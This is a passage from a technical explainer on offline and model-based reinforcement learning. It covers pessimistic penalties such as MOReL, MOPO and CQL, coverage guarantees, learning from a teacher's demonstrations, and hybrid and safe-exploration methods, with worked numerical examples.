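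Four networks can also agree on a wrong answer. If a robot's data include only slow movements, in which its wheels never slip, all four networks may predict that the wheels won't slip at high speed either. Planning makes these shared errors more likely to matter, because the planner searches for high predicted rewards and the detector blocks only errors on which the networks disagree. A KWIK learner's guarantee would hold under this search, because it covers inputs chosen by an adversary.

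Disagreement among networks is still a standard measure of uncertainty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related estimate from several networks, but warns that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the data, especially when coverage is limited. More networks may help. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that cutting the number of networks from 100 to 5 lowered their average benchmark score from 80.1 to 65.9. However, their method uses disagreement to decide when to end an imagined run and doesn't apply a penalty.

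β and the penalty are also hard to choose. Kidambi and colleagues set them by running policies in the real environment, though they did not train on these runs. Ni and colleagues tuned their settings the same way and describe this as common practice in offline benchmarks. A hospital that learns from records because it can't test policies on patients could not do this.

HALT exists only in the model. If a gust of wind pushes a real robot into a state outside the data, its policy still returns an action, but the plan gives no useful basis for choosing it because every action from that state led to HALT in planning. The designer must keep the detector running after training and separately program the robot to stop or call for help when it reaches such a state.

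### Results in 2020 and since

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots learning to move: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah. Each robot had five datasets of a million steps. One dataset came entirely from a partly trained policy, and the other four mixed in noisy and random actions. MOReL had the highest average return on 12 of the 20 datasets. The best earlier method was a variant of BRAC, which keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data. It had the highest average return on 5.

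MOReL scored highest in all ten settings for Hopper and Ant, but in only two of five for Walker2d and none for HalfCheetah. The comparison takes the earlier methods' scores from a previous paper, which gave no error bars. The table shows returns for the dataset without added noise and for a separate dataset collected by an untrained policy.

| Robot | Policy that collected the data | Best earlier method | MOReL | MOReL with data from an untrained policy |
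|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,202 | 2,774 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 2,907 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| Ant | 1,241 | 2,839 | 3,663 | 1,001 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 6,209 | 6,028 | 2,698 |

For three of the robots, MOReL's policy earned between two and a half and about three times as much reward as the policy that collected its data. It could improve on that policy despite its pessimism because it could combine known state-action pairs in new ways. It did far worse with data from an untrained policy, as one would expect from the corollary when the data contain little of what a good policy does.

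They also ran the same planner without the detector or the penalty. It reached returns similar to those of some earlier offline methods, but on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah its return could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement, while MOReL's rose almost steadily. A designer with access to the real environment could stop the unprotected planner at its peak. Offline, the designer sees only the model's estimate of the return, which may keep rising while the real return falls. MOReL's estimate never went far above the real return in these tests, in line with the theorem.

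These results were the state of the art in 2020. On D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets and the next best method averaged 54.9. In a later comparison by Ni and colleagues, the leading method, VIPO, averages 83.6, and their own method, which doesn't penalise unknown pairs, averages 80.1. The old and new figures aren't directly comparable, since MOPO, also from 2020, averages 36.6 in Kidambi and colleagues' table and 70.3 in the newer one.

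Researchers still end runs at the edge of the data. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) end imagined runs when a learned score marks the next state as implausible, and add a graded penalty for the remaining uncertainty. Their bound on the loss has a term like MOReL's, but it uses the probability that the optimal policy ever reaches a flagged pair instead of E[γ^T*], so it is looser when the policy reaches that pair late. They report an average score of 80.8 on D4RL.

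In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) question whether model exploitation explains the benchmark results. They replaced the learned model in a leading method with the true dynamics, which left no model errors to exploit and reduced the uncertainty penalty to zero. This should have improved performance, but scores on three Walker2d datasets fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8. HalfCheetah scores changed much less.

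Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short imagined runs that such methods use. If the agent can reach a state only on the last step of a run, it never tries any action there, so training never corrects that state's value. The agent then learns to head for whichever of these states has the most inflated value. Supplying the correct values for these states solved the problem in a small test environment, where they made up 0.4 per cent of the states the agent visited. Uncertainty penalties may therefore have worked on these benchmarks largely because they kept agents away from such states, which tend to lie far from the data.

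This finding applies less directly to MOReL's experiments, where imagined runs could last 400 or 500 steps. Sims and colleagues also note that learned models are unusually accurate on the main benchmarks, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. Running Kidambi and colleagues' unprotected planner with the true dynamics would show how much of its decline came from exploiting the model's errors.

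## Choosing how cautious to be

With a threshold of 0.15, MOReL doesn't penalise a state-action pair on which its networks' predictions differ by 0.149, but it sends a pair with a difference of 0.151 to HALT. Other offline methods subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, so the designer has to decide how large to make the penalty for a given level of uncertainty.

### From a bonus to a penalty

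Suppose an agent has records of two options and measures its uncertainty about each by 1/√n, as in the exploration bonuses described earlier.

| Option | Average reward | Trials | 1/√n | Average plus 1/√n | Average minus 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.61 | 0.19 |

An agent that adds the uncertainty picks B, and an agent that subtracts it picks A. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes its offline algorithm as an online method with the sign of the exploration bonus flipped.

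As with R-max and MOReL, only the online agent can discover that it chose wrongly. If B is as good as it looks, the offline agent loses 0.3 on every step.

The size of the term matters as well as its sign. If the agent subtracts β/√n, it prefers A only when β is above about 0.49. With β = 0.3, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.69, so the agent still picks B.

### Penalties based on counts

Some penalty is needed even when the data are good. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) has an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other action gives 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. Suppose the dataset has 990 trials of the best action and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the ten gave 1, and an agent that picks the action with the highest average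 reward will then choose one that did.

Their remedy is to choose the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the action's average reward minus a penalty from Hoeffding's inequality. At their recommended setting, the penalty is 0.07 for the best action and 2.24 for the others, so the best action scores 0.43 and an action that gave a reward of 1 on its only trial scores −1.24.

For full MDPs, they build the penalty into dynamic programming. Value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB) repeats the update

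Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a)V(s′), with b(s,a) = Vmax√(L/n(s,a)),

where V(s′) is the highest Q in state s′ and L grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. With high probability, b is larger than the estimation error for every pair, so the computed value of the agent's policy is never above its real value.

The constants in the proof are far too large to use. With 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a million recorded steps, L is about 48,000. The algorithm also splits the data into about 139 batches, one for each update and one for choosing a starting policy. No policy can be worth more than 10, but even if a whole batch consisted of a single state-action pair, that pair's penalty would be about 26, so every update would give negative values. The algorithm rejects updates that lower its values, which start at 0. With a penalty this large, it would therefore return its starting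 policy, which imitates the data by taking the most common action in each state.

Jin, Yang and Wang's version, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), is for tasks with a fixed number of steps and works backwards from the last one. It can use any penalty that bounds the estimation error with high probability. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) includes a version for small environments, with a penalty proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps and n is how many times the state-action pair occurs in the data. A pair that never occurs gets the same penalty as one that occurs once. For environments that are linear in known features, Jin, Yang and Wang prove that PEVI is close to the best possible in the worst case.

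### Penalties based on a model's error

Counts don't work for robots with continuous states, so MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, penalises the estimated error of a learned model instead. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u(s,a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that pair. They then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in the model.

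With rewards between 0 and 1, u can be the share of next-state probability that the model may have misplaced, and the theory sets λ = γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, λ is 9. If the model may misplace 5 per cent of the probability, in the worst case that 5 per cent leads to a state worth 0 instead of one worth 10. This lowers the expected value of the next state by 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, which equals λu = 9 × 0.05.

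The penalised value of any policy is therefore at most its real value. Let E(π) be the discounted sum of u along a policy π's run in the model. Yu and colleagues prove that, for every π,

real value of MOPO's policy ≥ real value of π − 2λE(π).

The policy that collected the data has a small E, so MOPO should do nearly as well as that policy or better. MOPO can also do nearly as well as a policy that takes a brief risk. Suppose a policy is worth 9, its first step has uncertainty u = 0.05, and the model is exact after that. MOPO's policy is then worth at least 9 − 18 × 0.05 = 8.1. MOReL with a strict threshold would send that first step to HALT.

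The difference is large in the two-door example. Suppose the agent knows both rooms, and every recorded opening of the left door led to the good room. MOPO values opening the door at 9 − 9u and staying at 5, so it opens the door once u is below 0.44. By Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of 5 per cent, ten recorded openings bring u below that threshold, whereas MOReL's detector needed 1.8 million for an error of at most 0.001.

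In practice, u is only an estimate, like MOReL's detector. Yu and colleagues train seven networks that each predict a next state and its standard deviation, keep the five most accurate, and use the largest standard deviation predicted by those five as u. This measure includes the environment's randomness, so an action with random results is penalized no matter how much data there is on it.

"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" tested whether the algorithm could go beyond its data. One test used records of a simulated cheetah learning to run, with the reward changed so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO's policy averaged 4,017, and the same algorithm without the uncertainty penalty averaged −981. In another test, MOPO used records of a simulated ant running straight ahead to learn to make it run at an angle. It succeeded at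 30 and 45 degrees, but at 60 degrees it did no better than the average recorded run.

### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither a model nor an estimate of uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss of an ordinary value-learning algorithm. In the form that *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) uses, the term is

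α × (average Q over sampled actions − average Q over actions in the data).

Suppose a state has two actions. The data contain only "left", which is worth 5, and the network estimates 8 for "right". With actions sampled evenly, the term is α × (6.5 − 5). Training reduces it by lowering the value of "right" and raising that of "left". The data keep the value of "left" close to 5, but there are no data for "right" to counteract the decrease, so its value falls until the agent chooses "left". The value of "left" may end up slightly too high, so the lower bound applies to the value of the whole policy, not to each action.

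CQL would lower the value of "right" even if the network's guess of 8 were correct. *COMBO*, which He describes, applies the same idea to data generated by a model, so it doesn't need an uncertainty estimate either.

| Method | What it penalises | What it guarantees | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB | Pairs with few observations | A loss of at most about twice the penalties the best policy would collect | Finitely many states and actions |
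| PEVI | Pairs with a large estimation error | The same, over a fixed number of steps | A valid bound on the error |
| MOPO | Pairs where the model may be wrong | The same, with λu as the penalty | A u that is never below the true error |
| CQL | Actions that are rare in the data | An estimate no higher than the policy's real value | A large enough α |

### Why data on one good policy are enough

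Write V for real values, Vp for pessimistic estimates, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the one the agent chooses. The agent's loss can be split into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − Vp(π*)] + [Vp(π*) − Vp(π̂)] + [Vp(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because the agent chose the policy with the highest estimate. The third is at most zero because pessimistic estimates are never above the real values. Only the first can be positive, and its size depends on how well the data cover the state-action pairs that the best policy visits.

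Without pessimism, the third bracket is the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of the policy it chooses. Nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, so earlier analyses assumed the data covered every policy. Jin, Yang and Wang call this problem spurious correlation, because the agent uses the same data to pick the policy and to estimate its value.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a number, C*. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of time the best policy spends on it by its share of the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 2 per cent of the data, C* is at least 5. If half the data come from the best policy and half from random actions, C* is at most 2, however large the environment is.

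The older measure takes the largest ratio over all policies. For records of careful drivers, it is infinite, because some possible policy drives in the oncoming lane and the records contain no such driving. C* can still be close to 1 for the same records.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, VI-LCB's loss is at most proportional to √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)), where N is the number of recorded steps. If C* is ten times as large, the agent needs ten times as much data for the same bound. A later version uses a penalty that also depends on how much the value of the next state varies. This reduces the power of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound from five to three, so at γ = 0.9 the agent needs a hundredth of the data for the same bound.

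When nearly all the data come from the best policy, the bound on VI-LCB's loss falls in proportion to 1/N, so a hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of a hundred instead of ten. Copying the most common action is less reliable. In one-step problems with several situations and C* = 1.2, it can lose at least 0.2 out of a possible 1, however much data there is, because the collector may have usually chosen the wrong action in some situations.

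*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the data don't cover the best policy, a conservative update can in certain settings come close to the best policy the data do cover. The result requires no assumption about coverage in advance.

### Whether pessimism is always needed

These results assume that the data include good behaviour. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop that assumption for one-step choices like the one between A and B. They study rules that add a positive, zero or negative multiple of the uncertainty to each average. All of these rules are equally good in the worst case, up to constant factors.

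Suppose B's true average is either 0.9 or 0.3. The agent that subtracts the uncertainty chooses A and loses 0.3 if B's average is 0.9, while the agent that adds it chooses B and loses 0.3 if B's average is 0.3. Neither agent can tell from the data which average is correct, and their worst possible losses are equal. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no offline rule can be the best possible on every individual problem.

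They then justify pessimism with a different criterion, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best option's value from the data. A pessimistic algorithm does well when the best option has been tried many times. When it has been tried only a few times, the problem is hard for any algorithm, so the criterion penalizes a large loss less.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the data came from. If a competent person chose the actions, they probably had reason to avoid an option tried only twice, so a penalty makes sense. The case for a penalty is much weaker if the option was rarely tried because it was new or because people chose others out of habit. The harm a mistake could do also matters. A hospital may prefer a treatment with a reliable record even if a newer one is equally likely to be better or worse.

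### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Pessimism can also have effects that the designer didn't intend. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including CQL. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They used 15 D4RL datasets of simulated robots and 15 robot-arm tasks, with ten training runs for each setting.

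Many agents still did well. On several datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, two provably pessimistic algorithms outperformed both the policy that collected the data and direct imitation. In a few cases they did better with a wrong reward than with the true one.

Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a pattern in the data. Recording stops when the robot falls, so the agent has no data on what comes afterwards and assumes the worst. With γ = 0.99, a reward of zero for every recorded step and −1 for every step outside the data, falling after 100 steps is worth about −37, and staying up for 1,000 steps is worth almost 0. Even if the reward for each recorded step were −0.5, falling after 100 steps would be worth about −68 and staying up for 1,000 about −50. The agent therefore learns to stay up, and in these datasets the longest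 runs also tend to go furthest.

The effect disappears without that pattern. All recorded runs of the HalfCheetah robot last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Agents with wrong rewards also did worse on datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, where an agent can stay within the data by behaving well or badly. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the Walker2d robot.

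A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is following its reward. A designer can check by retraining the agent with every reward set to zero. If the score hardly changes, the dataset is determining the behaviour. The dataset's influence can be useful for safety. Li, Misra and colleagues removed all unsafe steps from a set of safety benchmarks and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised methods and committed few safety violations, except on tasks that involved moving in circles. But if staying within the data means behaving badly, an agent may do so even when its reward is correct.

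### Setting the penalty

Yu and colleagues chose λ by trial. For most datasets they tried values of 1 and 5, with imagined runs of one or five steps, and reported the combination with the best final score in the real environment. A designer who can't test policies has to rely on indirect signs:

| What to check | Penalty probably too small | Penalty probably too large |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | Far above the best run in the data | Far below the average run in the data |
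| Imagined runs | Spend much of their time where the networks disagree | Never leave the most common actions |
| Repeated training | Very different policies each time | Nearly the same policy, close to imitation |

In the jumping task, the returns of agents trained without a penalty had a standard deviation of 5,625 across training runs, compared with 144 for MOPO. But on a Hopper dataset that was half expert data, MOPO scored 24, while the algorithm it extends, which has no penalty, scored 56 and imitation scored 112. The penalty seems to have made the agent too cautious there, keeping it away from good behaviour in the data, although the large variation between runs leaves some doubt.

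The right λ also depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the same λ has a tenth of the effect. Without a simulator, the designer can choose by training with a range of values and seeing where the policy changes. In the example with A and B, it changes at β = 0.49, and the designer can then ask someone who knows the task whether two trials of B are enough to act on.

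Researchers have recently tried to make the penalty more precise. Fang and colleagues, whose method also cuts off implausible imagined runs, penalise the models' disagreement about the next state's value instead of about the state itself. If the models predict that a robot will end up at different but equally good points on a flat floor, the penalty is almost zero. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate values from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to those of the policy that collected the data. They report that this reduces excessive pessimism and gives consistently higher D4RL scores than methods that use one step at a time.

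The distinctions between methods are also becoming less important. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOReL's cut-off, MOPO's penalty and COMBO's value update as parts that a designer can combine in one program. On D4RL, explicit caution now makes little difference among the top methods, since Ni and colleagues' method uses no penalty and scores almost as well as the leader.

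### Continuing to train online

An agent that has learned from a fixed dataset may later be able to act and collect more data. If it keeps subtracting the uncertainty, it may learn very little. In the example with A and B, it picks A every time, so A's score rises towards 0.6 while B's stays at 0.19.

If the designer switches the sign when online training begins, the agent tries B. Suppose B gives a reward of 0.3 on each of the next ten tries. Its average is then 0.4 and its score is 0.69, just below A's 0.70, so the agent goes back to A. It has lost 10 × 0.3 = 3 in reward compared with staying on A. If B instead averages 0.9, the agent gains 0.3 over A on every later step.

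Value estimates that are too low can also make performance drop at the start of online training. Suppose a cautious learner values its usual action at 3 when it is really worth 6, and then discovers by chance that another action is worth 4. It switches to the worse action until it corrects its estimate of the first.

The evidence on further training is limited. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) continued training several agents that had learned from fixed data without knowing their eventual task. Some of these agents used CQL-style caution. After 250,000 online steps, none of the methods consistently did better than at the start. Kim and Oh say their method also helps with the move to online training.

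Switching the sign also brings back the danger of traps. In the two-door example, the agent would open an untried door on its first online step. The designer should keep the penalty for any action the agent might not be able to undo.

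## Using a teacher's demonstrations instead of exploration

Abbeel and Ng considered E3 impractical for many real machines because it steers them towards whatever parts of the environment it has not yet modelled well. For an autonomous helicopter, these include states that lead to a crash, and in a chemical plant they may include an explosion. Their own helicopter first crashed when a human pilot explored its limits by moving the sticks through their full range. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

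In their alternative, a teacher who can already do the task demonstrates it, and the agent then runs only policies intended to do the task well.

### The algorithm

The designer knows the rewards and the horizon, so the agent must learn only the transitions. Let α be the shortfall the designer will accept.

1. The teacher performs the task a set number of times. The program records every state and action and averages the total rewards.
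2. Fit a transition model to all the data so far.
3. Find a policy whose value in this model is within α/8 of the best.
4. Run the policy several times in the real environment and record the results.
5. If its average total reward is at least the teacher's average minus α/2, stop and return the policy. Otherwise add the new data and go back to step 2.

The agent never visits a state just to learn about it. Abbeel and Ng had flown dozens of policies learned this way, and none deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot did. They also argue that a client would rather pay to test the best controller so far than to run a long series of experiments that only gather data.

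An agent that always follows its best guess can get stuck with the worse of two actions, as in the example with actions A and B. This can still happen when the agent learns from a teacher's demonstrations, but the agent won't end up doing much worse than the teacher.

### Why the failures come to an end

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is at least the teacher's minus α. The number of rounds is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, the maximum reward, 1/α and 1/δ. A similar result holds for continuous environments where the next state is a linear function of the action and of known features of the current state, plus noise.

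The proof first shows that, in every round, the model's value for the teacher's policy is within α/8 of the truth. This follows from the simulation lemma because the demonstrations cover the state-action pairs that the teacher visits often. The value must also stay accurate as later data is added. Later data can't change it much in a tabular model, where each pair has its own estimate. In a linear model, however, every observation affects the same weights, and the agent's tests may come from very different states.

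Abbeel and Ng therefore treat the later data as if an adversary had chosen them. With enough demonstrations, the true weights fit the data better than any weights that are wrong about the teacher's states. The margin grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the chance that later data ever reverse it falls exponentially as the margin grows.

Suppose a policy fails its test when the horizon is 10, rewards are up to 1, α = 1 and the teacher's policy is worth 8. The estimated averages are within α/16 of the true values, so the failed policy's true value is less than 7.625. In the model, the teacher's policy is worth at least 7.875. The planner chose the failed policy because its value in the model was within 0.125 of the best, so that value was at least 7.75, which is at least 0.125 too high.

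The simulation lemma in reverse implies that each run of that policy has at least a 1-in-160 chance of visiting a pair for which the model misplaces more than 0.0625 per cent of the probability. Every such visit improves the estimate for that pair, and the model becomes accurate there after a limited number of visits, so failures can't go on forever. R-max relies on the same kind of counting, but it seeks out unknown pairs, whereas this agent comes across them when its plans go wrong.

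The constants are as loose as those for KWIK-Rmax. With 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the formulas require about 310 trillion demonstrations and allow about 145 trillion rounds.

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used the algorithm for four aerobatic manoeuvres on a real helicopter, and none took more than three rounds of fitting a model and flying the resulting controller. For flips and rolls, they fitted the model to five minutes of flight in which a pilot swept each of the four controls through a range of frequencies. This first model was good enough, although the helicopter had stayed upright throughout the five minutes and the manoeuvres turn it upside down. The model could generalise this far because it predicts forces relative to the helicopter's own body, after subtracting gravity. The two "funnels",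 in which the helicopter tilts steeply and flies sideways in a circle, needed two more rounds because the first controllers did less well.

Abbeel and colleagues did not fly an exploring algorithm for comparison. The pilot's sweeps were also a form of exploration, but the pilot could judge how far to go.

### What the theorem does not promise

The tests can still take the agent into unknown states. The proof depends on this, since a failed policy helps only if it reaches state-action pairs whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. If the model wrongly predicts that the helicopter can pull out of a steep dive, the agent may attempt the dive. The theorem limits the number of failed policies but not the damage each one does. It also assumes that every run starts afresh, which would require repairing the helicopter after a crash.

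The target is also the teacher's performance, not the optimum. If the best policy is worth 9 and the teacher's is worth 4, the agent may stop at 3. But the proof only requires the first model to be accurate for one good policy, so a few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough. Even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the right states.

Finally, the true dynamics must belong to the class of models that the agent considers. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen if they don't. For example, the robot that moves 1 metre per step on carpet and 0.6 on gravel might have a model that allows only one step length. If the teacher demonstrates 100 steps on carpet, the model starts at 1 metre. If the agent's own tests then add 900 steps on gravel, the average falls to 0.64. The model now badly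 underestimates each step on the teacher's route, so the agent may undervalue that route.

Their remedy is to keep collecting demonstrations, so that half of each round's new data comes from the teacher and half from the agent's current policy. In the example, the estimate settles at 0.8 metres, which is wrong by 0.2 on both surfaces but no longer drifts away from the teacher's data. They prove that either the agent finds a policy nearly as good as the teacher's, or better, or no model in the class fits the combined data well, in which case the designer knows the class is too simple.

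They tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in noisy conditions. One version had a control delay that the model could not represent. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved on its first policy and then levelled off. With the even mix, the agent eventually did better than the expert controller that supplied the demonstrations, but this approach also requires the teacher to stay available.

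### Teachers who respond to mistakes

A demonstration is most useful when success depends on a long sequence of correct choices. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, notes that a learner might memorise such a sequence after seeing it once, whereas finding it by chance would take exponentially long. On the chain of 20 states described earlier, one demonstration could replace about a million random attempts.

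*Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) proves a general theorem about this advantage. In its protocol, the agent acts first. After each episode, a teacher who could have done better may provide a trace, which is a record of the states, actions and rewards when the teacher starts from the same state. The paper measures efficiency by the number of traces the agent receives from a teacher whose policy is better than the agent's by more than ε. The agent doesn't have to detect when its policy has come within ε of the teacher's.

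This agent can use a learner that never returns "I don't know", provided the number of its mistakes has a polynomial limit with high probability. Mistake-bound learners qualify, and so do KWIK learners that guess whenever they would have returned "I don't know". The agent simply plans with whatever the learner predicts. In each episode, one of three things happens:

- The model misjudges the agent's own policy by more than ε/2. The agent is then likely to meet a pair that the model has wrong, and it learns from its own experience.
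- The model is right about the agent's policy, and that policy is within ε of the teacher's. There is nothing to correct.
- The model is right about the agent's policy, but the teacher's is better by more than ε. The trace is then likely to contain a pair that the model has wrong.

To see why the trace helps, suppose that ε is 1, the teacher's policy is worth 9, and the agent's is worth 5 both in reality and in the model. The agent chose the best policy in its model, so the teacher's policy can't be worth more than 5 there. Since that policy is really worth 9, the model must be wrong about something the teacher does. The learners can make only a limited number of mistakes, so the agent needs only a limited number of traces.

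Conjunctions, which have an exponential KWIK bound, therefore become learnable. In the earlier example of a machine with 20 switches, one trace shows a working setting, which the agent can copy whenever it can set all the switches. If some switches are stuck in other positions in a later episode, the agent may wrongly predict that the machine won't start. Each new trace in such a case removes at least one false requirement, so the agent needs at most 20 more traces.

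Walsh and colleagues also combine the two kinds of learner. In a world of stackable blocks, an action works only if certain conditions hold, and even then it may fail by chance. A conjunction learner learns the conditions from traces, and a KWIK regression estimates the probabilities. The agent must know the possible effects in advance and receive a distinct signal when a condition is not met.

With three blocks and a teacher who acted optimally, the agent needed one trace to learn the conditions and avoid the unreliable versions of the actions. With four blocks, it needed two traces. When the teacher used the unreliable versions half the time, the agent still ended up acting optimally. A KWIK agent without a teacher had to explore a great deal to find the conditions.

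They also had a person drive a small Lego robot that was learning to act as a taxi. With the behaviour near walls already programmed, the robot had 6 situations to learn about and needed 5 traces and 159 steps. Without that knowledge, it had 60 situations to learn about and needed 10 traces and 516 steps. The trials ended once the robot had completed the task twice by itself, which is a modest standard for reliability.

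### When the teacher should hold back

An agent that relies on a pessimistic model may need too many demonstrations from its teacher. In an ordinary finite MDP, it acts only in the part of the environment the teacher has shown it, so the number of demonstrations it needs can grow with the number of state-action pairs, even though R-max could learn the same environment without a teacher.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, give the agent a learner that may do both things a limited number of times, return "I don't know" and make mistakes. The agent is optimistic about pairs for which the learner returns "I don't know", as in KWIK-Rmax, and trusts the learner's predictions for the rest. Before each episode, it reports the return it expects. If its model is accurate enough to value policies to within ε/2, the teacher provides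 a trace only when

expected return reported by the agent < value of the teacher's policy − ε/2.

If the agent reports a lower expected return than the teacher's policy achieves, its model undervalues that policy, and a trace will probably correct it. If the agent reports too high a return, it will discover the mistake by acting. A teacher who saw only the agent's results couldn't tell these cases apart and would waste traces on an agent that was still exploring productively. With the reports, the number of traces depends only on mistakes that make the model too pessimistic.

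An experiment compared three agents in the blocks world over 30 trials, with a teacher who used the unreliable actions half the time. The KWIK agent always predicted a high return, so it received no traces and spent its time testing possible conditions. The agent that never returns "I don't know" learned the conditions from the first trace, but the teacher kept stepping in for several more episodes while the agent learned the probabilities. The mixed agent usually received one trace and explored the probabilities by itself, which was also faster. In two of its episodes, an unlucky estimate led the teacher to step in again.

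In another test, a hunter lost 5 points for every step that a monster was alive. It could shoot the monster or pick berries for 2 points. The teacher hunted as well as possible but ignored the berries. The mixed agent discovered the berries by exploring. As it learned that it could do little else, its expected return fell, which prompted the teacher to show it how to hunt, mostly between episodes 2 and 10. The mixed agent ended up both hunting and picking berries, so it outperformed its teacher. The agent that never returns "I don't know" learned to hunt but rarely found the berries.

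If the agent can't report its expected return, the teacher can first watch many episodes to estimate the agent's ability. In either case, the bound assumes that avoiding demonstrations matters far more than avoiding the agent's own mistakes. That was reasonable for the tasks with blocks and berries. For flying a helicopter, avoiding mistakes matters more, and the teacher doesn't step in when the agent is overconfident.

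### Combining logged data with new experience

More recent methods often learn values directly from a pool of logged and new data, without a model. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, use a simple loop called Hy-Q. The agent runs the policy that looks best under its current values, adds the results to the logged data, and refits the values to the whole pool, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. As in Abbeel and Ng's proof, the agent's own runs expose overestimates, and the logged data keep the estimates accurate for a good policy.

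Their guarantee requires the logged data to cover a good policy, although the data may also contain plenty of bad behaviour. It also requires the environment to have a limited kind of complexity and the chosen class of value functions to suit it. They knew of no computationally efficient algorithm that works under these conditions with only logged data or only new experience. The advantage they prove is computational. For small environments whose states can be listed in a table, they cite an earlier result that logged data bring no statistical improvement.

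On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hy-Q started with 100,000 logged steps and learned nearly ten times faster than random network distillation. CQL, which used only the logged data, failed completely. Direct imitation did reasonably well when at least 80 per cent of the steps came from an expert policy, but failed when half of them were random. The comparison with random network distillation doesn't count the experience used to produce the expert.

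*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) describes a related method, RLPD, which draws half of every training batch from logged data and half from new experience. It also normalises the value network, which limits extreme value estimates for actions outside the data. Across 30 tasks, RLPD outperformed earlier methods by up to 2.5 times, and the exact proportions of logged and new data made little difference as long as some of the data were new. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses the same method and can take demonstrations as the logged data.

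According to *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026), these guarantees typically assume that the logged and new data follow the same transition probabilities, and the theory for other cases is still limited. This matters when the recordings come from a simulator or an older machine, where those probabilities may differ.

Neither Hy-Q nor RLPD keeps the agent out of danger while it learns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a cautious policy, which might come from logged data or a simulator. Besides rewards, the environment has costs, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. Before each action, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches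 the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

For example, with a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.3, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 0.5, but not one with 0.8. During planning, an imagined run ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, much as MOReL's runs end in HALT. Instead of MOReL's fixed penalty, the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. This gives it a reason to look for safe behavior that earns more.

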